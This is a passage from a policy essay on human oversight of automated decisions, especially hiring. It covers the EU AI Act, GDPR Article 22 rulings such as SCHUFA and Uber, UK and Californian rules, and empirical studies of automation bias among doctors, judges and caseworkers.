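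The standard on oversight, prEN 18229-3:2026, is still a draft. BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* describes it as intended for all sectors, and primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service. Employers would therefore mostly encounter the standard through the tools and instructions they receive.

The table of contents in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of the draft, divides oversight measures into three categories. In *retrospective review*, a person examines what the system has already done, for instance by reading a sample of last month's red applications. In *alert-triggered intervention*, the reviewer acts when a warning appears, perhaps because the system could not parse a CV. In *continuous monitoring*, the reviewer watches the system as it runs, which a hiring team could do by tracking the share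 of applicants in each colour. These hiring examples are illustrative. Each measure misses different problems. For example, a reviewer who waits for alerts is prone to omission errors, where a problem goes unnoticed because the system did not flag it.

The draft has separate clauses on functions to disregard, override and reverse an output, and another on bringing the system into a safe state. A provider that offered only a "reject suggestion" button would have to explain how it serves all of these purposes. Other clauses cover the time people have to react, situations where nobody could intervene in real time, and "overload and conflict". The overload clause matters because Article 14 never mentions workload. The draft also sets conditions for leaving measures to deployers and limits the risk that may remain, which could stop providers from passing the problem of oversight on to deployers.

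The draft has two clauses on automation bias, one on awareness and one on testing. For remote biometric identification, it covers ways to keep reviewers independent of each other and technical ways to stop the system from releasing unreviewed matches.

DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and accepted comments until 7 October. No result of the enquiry appears to be public as of early December. If the result is positive, CEN and CENELEC (2025), two of the European standards organisations, can skip the formal vote under an exceptional measure they adopted to speed up the AI standards. If they do, they will deal with the comments in the next version, and the first published version could contain faults that commenters have already pointed out.

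Outsiders find it hard to follow how EU standards for AI are developed. The full draft costs at least €105.20 in Germany, even though it may determine what oversight means for millions of job applicants. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, intervened on 27 November.

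An organisation can use the guidance in ISO/IEC 42105 to design its human oversight, but following it does not create a presumption of conformity with Article 14. Only a harmonised standard whose reference is published in the Official Journal creates that presumption.

### Awareness of automation bias, or less of it?

Under Article 14(4)(b), reviewers must be able "to remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on the system. A provider could meet the literal requirement with a good warning. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the provision as a duty to notify. They argue that it should instead require effective measures that make automation bias less likely.

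Research supports them on the practical point, since Parasuraman and Manzey found that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias. The structure of Article 14 also supports them. If oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks, and people must be able to oversee the system effectively, it would be odd if the provider only had to give a warning that is known not to work.

The Act's wording counts against Laux and Ruschemeier, though, because legislators could have required a reduction in risk but wrote "aware" instead. An opinion of the European Parliament had called for safety by design and meaningful oversight "in order to overcome such automation bias", but Laux and Ruschemeier themselves note that the recitals of the final Act no longer explicitly recognise this risk. A provider could also fairly object that it should not have to guarantee a result that depends on somebody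 else's staffing.

Reducing automation bias can also do harm. A provider that worries about liability might design the screen to cast doubt on every score. Recruiters would then reject more wrong scores, but also more right ones. Overriding a correct output is a *false override*, and in hiring it may mean that a suitable green applicant loses an interview. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that false overrides would harm the deployer and the people affected. They think the Act may reflect a choice to tolerate such human errors to keep decisions in human hands.

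Even if the law requires a reduction, an authority will struggle to prove that a provider has failed to achieve one. A reviewer's agreement with the system proves little by itself, so the authority needs to compare many decisions with the right answers, and in recruitment people often disagree about who the right candidate was. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe a dilemma between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments with real overseers, which take a lot of resources and would have to cover very diverse workplaces.

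On balance, paragraph 4(b) alone probably requires only awareness, but the article as a whole requires more. Suppose a provider's own trials showed that recruiters accept nearly every wrong score despite the warning. The provider could still claim to have made them aware of the bias, but could hardly claim that they oversee the system effectively. The draft standard's clause on testing also suggests that awareness is not enough, because a provider that only had to notify people would have little reason to test them. The Act sets no threshold for how much bias is too much. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, and that both providers and deployers be responsible for that bias.

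### Every case, or the system as a whole?

The other dispute is whether someone has to review each decision. Baum and Laux call a person whose approval is required a gate, and a person who monitors a switch. They think Article 14 requires a switch. They define an overseer as someone who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to consciously monitor operations and intervene where necessary, so as to substantially reduce the risks from AI. An overseer can do this without taking part in every decision.

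They say they do not set out to explain the Act's own terms, but its text gives their view some support. Article 14 covers overseeing a system while it is in use, and the first of the five abilities it lists is monitoring the system's operation. The two-person rule for biometric matches also supports their view, since it applies "in addition" to the other measures and forbids any action on a match until two people have confirmed it. If Article 14 already required someone to confirm every output of every high-risk system, this rule would add only a second person, and lawmakers would probably have worded it that way. The draft standard's categories fit as well, since none of the three is approval of each case.

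Two provisions, however, suggest that the reviewer must be able to judge individual cases. Under Article 14(4)(d), she must be able to disregard or override the output "in any particular situation", and a person who sees only monthly statistics cannot do that for an applicant whose rejection went out three weeks ago. Paragraph 4(b), on automation bias, specifically mentions systems that provide recommendations for decisions "to be taken by natural persons". This wording implies that a person decides, and it would be strange to protect her from automation bias if her judgement on the individual case did not matter.

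These passages require that a reviewer be able to intervene in any individual case, but not that she examine every case, so they seem better read as requiring supervision of the system. Individual review can still be necessary because oversight measures must be commensurate with the risk, for instance where later review couldn't undo a mistake's effects on the person concerned.

In the hiring example, a recruiter's signature on each of the assumed 1,200 rejections a month would not by itself satisfy Article 14, because she could sign them all without noticing that the score penalises career breaks. Someone independent has to look at the pattern across cases, and Baum and Laux would add another layer to check whether the organisation follows the law. Where the recruiter must both decide and oversee, they would have the software show her when her decisions diverge from an independent benchmark,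 such as a second recruiter's blind reading of the same applications. A benchmark built from the system's own scores would not work, because it would reward her for agreeing with them.

The same reading might allow an employer to send some rejections that nobody has examined individually, if it supervises the system well enough for the risk. Whether it may do so also depends on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's data protection law, which concerns how the decision about each applicant was made.

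## When a signature counts as a human decision in law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The regulation's recitals mention online recruiting without human intervention as an example. A decision is *solely automated* if an organisation takes it without meaningful human involvement, even if a person clicked to confirm it. Article 22 has applied since 2018, while the AI Act's oversight duties are still a year away.

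In the hiring example, if the recruiter's signature makes a rejection a human decision, Article 22 does not apply, although the rest of the GDPR does. Otherwise, the employer needs one of three exceptions: the decision is necessary for a contract with the applicant, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the applicant has explicitly consented. An employer that relies on contract or consent must let the applicant obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also tell applicants, without being asked, that it takes automated decisions, and give them meaningful information about the logic and the expected consequences. Applicants have a separate right to request this information. Fines for breaches can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, more than the AI Act's limit for failures of oversight.

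The exceptions do not suit hiring well. An applicant can hardly consent freely if she thinks refusing will lose her the chance of the job. The contract exception is more promising, since the EU's data protection authorities accept in guidelines from 2018 that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. An employer with 2,400 a month, the figure assumed in the example, would have a weaker case.

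Under the same guidelines, organisations must not fabricate human involvement to escape Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Two sets of court rulings from 2023 show what this can mean in practice.

### SCHUFA and the score as a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay a loan and sells the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said the lenders made the actual decisions. She complained to the data protection authority in Hesse, which rejected her complaint, and then went to court. The German court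 referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU).

In the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges split Article 22 into three conditions: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. They held that "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a score. SCHUFA's scoring met the second condition because it is profiling. For the third, the judges relied on the German court's finding that banks almost always refuse a loan when the score is too low. They concluded that the score is itself the decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it.

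The CJEU also argued that a narrower reading would leave a gap in legal protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had not taken a decision, and the bank could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court described Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it protects people even if they do not object.

The judges asked how much the outcome depended on the score, not how carefully a bank employee had read the loan application. A solely automated decision can therefore take place earlier in the process even when an organisation has a person sign every decision.

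How far this applies to hiring is unsettled. The judges' broad reading of "decision" is not limited to credit, and an employer that rejects nearly everyone with a low score closely resembles the banks. But the judges also stressed that three parties were involved. An employer that runs a hiring tool itself, or has a vendor run it on its behalf, is normally responsible for both the score and the rejection, so there is less of a gap to close. This difference in the number of parties probably matters little if the recruiter rejects red applicants unread, because the rejection itself is then solely automated. It matters more if she reads the applications but usually agrees with the score.

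The judgment does not define "strongly" either. A high rate of agreement is poor evidence of reliance, and this applies to the Durham police, who frequently followed their risk tool. In the hiring example, 5% of the red applicants are assumed to be suitable, so a recruiter who judged every red application perfectly without looking at the score would still agree with it 95% of the time.

### What was missing at Uber and Ola

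In April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA judgment, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on drivers' cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one, Uber had closed drivers' accounts over alleged fraud after its software flagged them. Uber said that specialists in Kraków had investigated each case and that two had to agree before it closed an account. In 2021, a lower court had accepted this as human involvement.

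The appeal court disagreed. It considered the human step little more than symbolic, because Uber had not explained what qualifications and knowledge the specialists had, and nobody had heard the drivers' side in person before dismissing them. In the simpler Ola case, software made deductions from drivers' earnings, and the company could not show that a person had meaningfully assessed them.

Uber's specialists may have been highly competent, but the court ruled only on what Uber had proved. A company that says a person took a decision may therefore have to show what that person knew and did. A second signature did not help Uber, and a log recording only who clicked and when probably would not have helped either.

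### The Dutch regulator's four headings

In July 2025, the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published guidance to help organisations design meaningful human intervention. The guidance groups the relevant factors under four headings but sets no threshold for what counts as meaningful.

- *People* covers the reviewer's knowledge, training and authority to depart from the output. Uber's evidence about its specialists was weak here.
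- *Technology and design* covers what the system shows her and how. A screen that opens with a red label and hides the application behind a link makes it harder to reach an independent view.
- *Process* covers when she steps in and whether she has enough time. A recruiter who gets the file after the rejection has gone out cannot influence it.
- *Governance* covers the organisation's responsibility for all this, including who arranges the training and who checks that the intervention works in practice.

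The last two headings are useful because they shift attention away from the individual reviewer. If a recruiter has to clear 120 applications in a morning, the authority can ask who set that target, and more training for the recruiter would not be an adequate response. The guidance does not bind courts, but it comes from the body that enforces the GDPR in the Netherlands.

### The attempt to rewrite Article 22

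In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in its Digital Omnibus, which is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI that has already become law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the changes would weaken Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The Commission also wanted to clarify that an automated decision can be "necessary" for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That would help an employer who wants software to reject applicants whom a recruiter could have assessed.

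The member states, which negotiate in the Council of the EU, were sceptical at first. Their first draft dropped the change and kept the prohibition, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed this. A later draft, the Council's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), dated 21 May, was more mixed. One recital again describes a right not to be subject to such decisions, but also appears to keep the Commission's point about necessity. It adds that an organisation should choose the least intrusive of several equally effective automated solutions. A recital only helps courts interpret a law, but this one could influence how they read the contract exception.

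The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's summary, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, does not mention Article 22, which suggests that the Council wants no major change to it, though a summary could easily omit a recital. *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use*, from The Paypers, notes that Parliament had not yet adopted its position then. The two still have to negotiate, so Article 22 remains unchanged for now.

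Other parts of the proposal could make automated decisions harder to discover. The Uber drivers built their cases on requests for their personal data, and the Commission wants to let organisations refuse more of these requests as abusive. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports on a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the proposal weakens the data protection rights of all workers in the EU.

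### The British definition

Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, according to *Automated decision-making* (Leiu, 2026). Article 22A defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Article 22B restricts such decisions when they use sensitive data, such as health data. As safeguards, Article 22C requires the organisation to inform people about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest it. Article 22D lets a minister specify by regulation what counts as meaningful involvement.

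In the EU, an employer whose recruiter only rubber-stamps automated rejections may be breaking a ban on automating such decisions. In Britain, employers are usually allowed to automate rejections if they provide the required safeguards, so the main problem with a token review there is that applicants do not get those safeguards.

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, published draft guidance on these articles on 31 March 2026. In ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a chapter of that draft, the regulator lists what the person involved should do or have:

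- assess the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have suitable training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors on which the decision was based.

The list is not exhaustive, and the reviewer should apply it every time she makes a decision about a person. Occasional spot checks are not enough, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review must also happen before the organisation applies the decision. If the hiring software sends rejections overnight and the recruiter looks at them in the morning, the rejections are solely automated, however carefully she reads them. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the reviewer was involved.

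This is stricter in one respect than Article 14 of the AI Act. An employer could perhaps satisfy Article 14 by supervising the system as a whole, yet still be making solely automated decisions about every applicant whose file nobody reads.

People who design a system or choose its weights do not count as involved in its decisions, because they do their work long before anyone applies. But the ICO accepts that some automated outcomes are really human decisions. If a shop decides in advance which payment cards to accept, the software only applies the shop's rule. A hiring tool that removes applicants without a legally required licence is arguably similar. A suitability score is different because the tool evaluates the applicant, even if a recruiter picked the qualities it looks for.

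The legal test works less well for summaries than for AI outputs that already resemble a decision. Suppose the asylum caseworker reads only the AI summary and signs a refusal. Her review looks inadequate by the last criterion because she has not considered the full interview. But the summary did not recommend a refusal. She drew that conclusion herself, so it would be odd to call her decision solely automated. Even so, a fact missing from the summary could harm the applicant as much as a wrong score.

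The consultation on the draft guidance closed on 29 May, and no final version appears to have come out by early December. According to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), the guidance will inform a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions, which the regulator has yet to write.

### Glancing at the red candidates

The ICO had already talked to over 30 employers, who took part voluntarily, about how they use hiring tools, as Society for Computers & Law's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports. The conversations ran from March 2025 to January 2026, according to a commentary published by Chambers, a legal directory. The regulator concluded that many employers who automate recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions.

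Most of the employers disagreed and told the regulator that their tools only supported decisions, because hiring managers had to review the scores on a dashboard and select candidates by hand. But the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, a chapter of the resulting report, describes frequent evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. The employers could not consistently show what they had done to stop managers relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications.

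One case study is almost the same as the hiring example. A tool rates candidates red, amber or green, and the manager can open every candidate's answers. She has been trained to review all the scores. In practice she starts with the green candidates, may review some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections rubber-stamped and therefore solely automated. The manager has access to the answers and permission to disagree with the ratings, but she uses neither when she rejects the red candidates.

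The sample is small and the employers volunteered, so the study cannot show how common the problem is. The problem may well be worse elsewhere, because employers with something to hide had little reason to take part. The ICO also cites a survey by Zinc, which sells background checks, of 1,000 British HR and recruitment professionals. In that survey, 37% said they automated rejections entirely.

One hiring process can contain both kinds of decision. Suppose the recruiter in the hiring example reads all 400 green applications and half of the 800 amber ones, then rejects the other 400 amber and all 1,200 red applicants after a glance. The same person, using the same screen, would have made 800 human decisions and confirmed 1,600 solely automated ones. If the employer told applicants that "a recruiter reviews every application", that would be true for only a third of them.

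The division also works against the people who need protection most. Applicants with high scores get a careful human reading, while those with low scores, whom a mistake in the score would harm, get the automated decision. An employer therefore cannot classify the process by looking at how it treats successful candidates. The ICO expects it either to ensure meaningful involvement in every decision about every candidate or to apply the safeguards for automated decisions. (Whether full automation with safeguards is better than a weak review is a separate question.)

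Meaningful involvement for everyone would take a lot of staff time. At an assumed five minutes each, the 1,200 red applications would take 100 hours a month. It is also hard to say when a glance becomes a review. A recruiter can see within seconds that an applicant lacks a compulsory qualification, and that still seems to be a real judgement. The draft sets no minimum time, probably wisely, but this leaves employers and the regulator to argue about whether a quick decision involved a real review.

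### Does a narrow definition reward token review?

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) objected to the draft guidance in June. It fears that the guidance's scope leaves a "massive loophole" because a company could have a person press a button while the software makes all the meaningful decisions.

The ICO does not appear to have replied to EPIC directly, but its draft already requires human involvement to be active and more than a token gesture. The rules therefore still cover a decision when a person only presses a button, as with the red candidates in the case study, so EPIC's objection is mistaken as a reading of the text.

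It is more convincing as a prediction of what companies will do. The company classifies the decision first, and it gains a lot by calling the decision human, since it then does not owe the applicant the Article 22C safeguards. An applicant who receives a rejection with a recruiter's name on it cannot easily find out that the recruiter spent three seconds on her file. The ICO discovered the problem by talking to employers, most of whom had classified their own processes wrongly. Records of what the reviewer did would help, but a company that keeps poor records is harder to catch.

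EPIC also notes that a successful challenge may come too late. A wider definition would give more people the right to challenge a decision, but it would not solve that problem.

### California and a comparison of the tests

Binding regulations from California's privacy regulator cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as employment, lending, housing, education and healthcare. A business avoids these rules if a human reviewer knows how to interpret and use the output, reviews and analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision. Otherwise the business has to notify people beforehand, explain its use of the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. Businesses that already use such technology for significant decisions must comply by 1 January 2027.

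| Test | Power | Knowledge | Timing | Evidence considered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU authorities' guidelines, 2018 | Authority to change the decision | Competence to change it | Before the final decision | All relevant data |
| Amsterdam appeal ruling on Uber, 2023 | Agreement of two employees did not suffice | Uber had to show their qualifications and knowledge | Review before dismissal did not suffice | No personal hearing of the drivers |
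| Dutch guidance, 2025 | Authority to depart from the output | Training and understanding of the system | While she can still influence the result, with enough time | Relevant information, clearly presented |
| ICO draft, 2026 | Discretion and authority to alter the decision | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Before the decision takes effect, in every case | The data and factors behind the decision |
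| California, compliance from 2027 | Authority to make or change the decision | How to interpret and use the output | No separate rule | The output and any other relevant information |

All of them require more than formal power, so an override button alone satisfies none of them. They differ more on what the reviewer must know. A recruiter in California must be able to interpret a score of 60, while her British colleague should also understand the system's logic and limitations, which may be impossible if the vendor keeps them secret. California is clearer that the reviewer must consider information beyond the output, which matters when a score omits something important, such as the reason for a career break.

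An employer that operates in several places could reasonably combine the strictest parts of these tests. A trained reviewer would examine the application as well as the score in every case before the decision goes out, and she could change the decision herself. But none of the tests sets a minimum for how many wrong outputs she has to catch, so she could meet every condition and still follow a wrong score.

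## How far reviewers follow AI advice

Studies differ widely on how often qualified people follow a wrong AI output. In one experiment, even very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the cases when a tool's output was wrong. In an American child-welfare office, by contrast, staff overrode many wrong risk scores. In a bail court, most judges who overruled an algorithm would have done better to follow it.

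### Doctors who received wrong advice

Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and about 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician. Half of the physicians were offered the model's original recommendations, and the other half were offered a set in which the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six.

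The physicians who received flawed advice scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. Their first choice of diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. Since the advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the drop in those cases was probably about twice as large.

Both groups had AI advice, however, so the trial cannot show how well either would have done without it. Part of the gap may come from losing good advice rather than from being misled by bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation in which wrong recommendations pushed the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below their baseline without advice.

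The result does not seem limited to one version of ChatGPT. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked with six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained planted errors. Physicians who also saw accuracy ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

A crossover experiment with knee scans gives a more detailed picture, because every participant judged the same cases with and without AI. Forty clinicians from 20 hospitals examined MRI scans of 200 knees for a torn ligament, in two rounds at least two weeks apart. Their accuracy was 87.2% alone and 96.4% with the AI diagnosis on the screen. The AI by itself was right about 91% of the time, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did separately. The published percentages allow a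 breakdown of all 8,000 pairs of diagnoses:

| AI diagnosis | Clinician without AI | Share of all pairs | Clinician right with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 80.2% | Nearly always |
| Right | Wrong | 10.7% | 97% of the time |
| Wrong | Right | 7.0% | 76% of the time |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2.1% | 38% of the time |

The AI's advice led clinicians to correct a mistake 833 times and to abandon a correct diagnosis 132 times, so on balance it helped a great deal. But a reviewer is there to catch the AI's mistakes, which are in the last two rows. The *catch rate*, the share of wrong AI outputs that the reviewer corrects, was about 67%. The same clinicians had diagnosed 77% of those scans correctly without AI, so the advice made them less accurate when it was wrong.

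Warnings did not stop the AI from misleading clinicians in the knee experiment. Beforehand, the organisers showed them examples of wrong AI diagnoses and told them not to depend on the system when its confidence, displayed in colour on the screen, was low. Even so, the AI misled clinicians most often in a range that the screen showed as only 25% confidence. The organisers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them. In the Home Office's asylum pilot, none of the caseworkers interviewed thought the summaries had swayed them either, but the knee experiment suggests that such answers are weak evidence.

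A person can make the same mistake as an AI tool without automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with trainee radiologists, counted a response as automation bias whenever it matched the AI's wrong suggestion, though some trainees might have made the same mistake alone. In the knee experiment, both the clinician and the AI were wrong in 3% of the pairs, and in more than 40% of these the clinician had also been wrong without AI.

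### Does expertise protect?

The best-known evidence that experts are vulnerable to wrong AI advice is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023). In the study, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that the researchers had written but presented as coming from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' trust in the system, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

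*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that when the AI's suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists graded correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced radiologists, it fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience helped, but a department that relied on its most senior radiologists to catch such errors would still have missed more than half.

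A smaller experiment found that experience gave more protection. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at 20 brain scans, some of which the AI had wrongly marked as showing an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated the wrongly marked scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers gave that rating 19 times in each round. Nine readers are too few to settle the matter. A false mark may also be easier for an expert to reject than a wrong grade, because it directs her to a particular spot where she can see that the vessel is normal.

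Findings that a tool fails to mark are harder to notice. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports on an eye-tracking study of radiologists. When the AI wrongly indicated that there was no cancer, the median share of cancers they found fell from 71% to 39%. They also looked at the cancers less often and for less time. These misses are omission errors, and the eye tracking suggests that in many cases the radiologist never noticed anything to judge.

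In the knee experiment, the AI misled each of the nine specialists an average of 1.6 times over 200 scans, and each non-specialist clinician 4.5 times. But it also corrected the non-specialists about 36 times each, and the specialists only four. If an employer took the tool away from the clinicians it misled most, the non-specialists would lose it, even though they gained the most from it.

Reviewers can also distrust or override automated advice even when it is better than their own judgement, a tendency called *algorithm aversion*. According to Medical Economics, an American magazine for physicians, it is strongest among highly trained experts. Hiring only senior reviewers may therefore reduce automation bias somewhat but lead to more unjustified overrides.

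### Recruiters, lenders and officials

The evidence on automation bias is less uniform for decisions about people than for reading scans. These decisions usually lack the kind of right answer that a specialist can often see in a scan.

In 2025 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published an experiment in which 1,400 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. This was probably because each recommendation looked reasonable by itself, and the bias showed only across many decisions.

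In 2023, by contrast, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found in three experiments in the Netherlands that participants followed an algorithm's prediction no more readily than the same prediction from a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice more readily when it fitted a stereotype about an ethnic group, whether it came from an algorithm or a person. This pattern did not appear in the third experiment, which was conducted with civil servants. That experiment took place soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud, partly with the help of an algorithm, and the researchers suspect this had made officials more alert.

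Selective deference is a particular worry in hiring. If recruiters question low scores only for applicants who remind them of their colleagues, their overrides will correct mistakes only for that group. This bias would not show up in the total number of overrides.

People may also follow advice because it protects them from blame. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which American bail judges received explicit recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences of certain decisions for judges. For example, if a defendant commits a crime after being released, the judge can point out that the algorithm recommended release. Such a judge may already understand how accurate the algorithm is, in which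 case training her about automation bias would not address her reason for following it.

### Screeners who caught wrong scores

The strongest evidence that human review can work comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Call workers there take reports of suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses government records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If the part of the score that predicts a child's removal from home is 18 or higher, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

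A technical fault then caused the tool to show some wrong scores, often because a database query returned zero where the records held something else. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they had made. Nobody had told the workers which scores were wrong, but they were less likely to follow the tool when it showed a wrong score, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to depart from it.

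The workers probably did not need to know, because they had heard the call and could open the same records that the tool was supposed to use. If the tool missed earlier reports about a family, the worker could still find them. A summary of the research in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)* also credits the workers' access to the correct information and their freedom to use it. When the score was low, they used their own experience and outside information and opened investigations that the tool did not recommend.

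Most of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, so the study did not test gross failures. It counted a score as wrong if it differed from what the tool should have shown, but a correctly calculated score can still misjudge a child's risk. The workers would have had no way to notice if the tool had ignored something that was also missing from the records and the call. Still, the study shows that staff under real pressure can depart from wrong scores when they have another source of information. Laboratory experiments with a single image cannot test this very well.

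### Overrides that made decisions worse

Bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city could also override the recommendations they were given, and often did. They saw a risk assessment for each defendant with a recommendation to release or detain. Their legal task was to release most people while limiting *misconduct*, meaning missed court dates and new arrests before trial.

To find out whether the overrides helped, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, compared each judge's rate of defendant misconduct with the rate the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. Keeping the share equal prevents a strict judge from looking skilful merely because she released fewer people. Nobody knows what the detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so lenient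 judges had released many people similar to those strict judges detained, and the economists used the outcomes of those released to estimate the missing ones.

Judges' overrides of the algorithm increased misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better to choose their overrides by flipping a coin. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm, but that is only about six people. The study covers 62 judges, according to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judicial decisions.

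Those few judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates to the rest and for defendants who looked similar on paper, and they were no more experienced. They differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. The weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. They also put too much weight on an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had committed a serious violent offence while on release.

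The law directed these judges to focus on misconduct risk, and Angelova and colleagues found similar results with several definitions of misconduct. The objection that reviewers rightly care about more than the predicted risk is stronger in other settings. For instance, a child-welfare worker may have a good reason not to investigate a high-risk case, such as a colleague's visit to the family last week.

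Public pressure made the judges follow the algorithm more often but did not noticeably improve their decisions about whom to release. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), by the same three economists, found that judges followed recommendations to detain high-risk defendants much more often just before a contested election and went back to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct by defendants hardly changed.

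Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found a similar pattern in hiring. Managers who often overrode a test's recommendations ended up with worse hires overall. Many of them presumably believed they could see something in a candidate that the test had missed.

These cases fit the results of a 2024 meta-analysis of more than a hundred studies by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Humanwashing*. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. They lost accuracy in decision tasks and gained in tasks that involved creating something. The combination did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed the people, but adding the AI produced a gain when it did not. A later review of 52 clinical studies, which Medical Economics quotes, also found that doctors working with AI did not outperform medical AI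 alone.

A combination of person and AI can do worse than "the better of the two" and still do much better than an unaided person, which is often what an organisation had before. Some combinations do meet this standard, as the clinicians who read the knee scans did. But on these averages, a person with the final say is more likely to lower a strong system's accuracy than to raise it.

### When errors are rare

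When a system is more accurate, the reviewer has fewer mistakes to correct and more correct outputs that she might wrongly override. In the hiring example, 60 of the 1,200 applicants marked red each month are assumed to be suitable. Suppose also that a recruiter reads all 1,200 applications, recognises half of the suitable people and mistakes 5% of the unsuitable ones for suitable. She would invite 30 people whom the score had wrongly marked red and 57 whom it had marked correctly. Almost two-thirds of her overrides would be wrong, even though she is far better than chance at telling the two groups apart.

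Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the reviewer's catch rate and *f* the share of right outputs that she overrides. Her overrides reduce the total number of mistakes only if

*c* × *e* > *f* × (1 − *e*)

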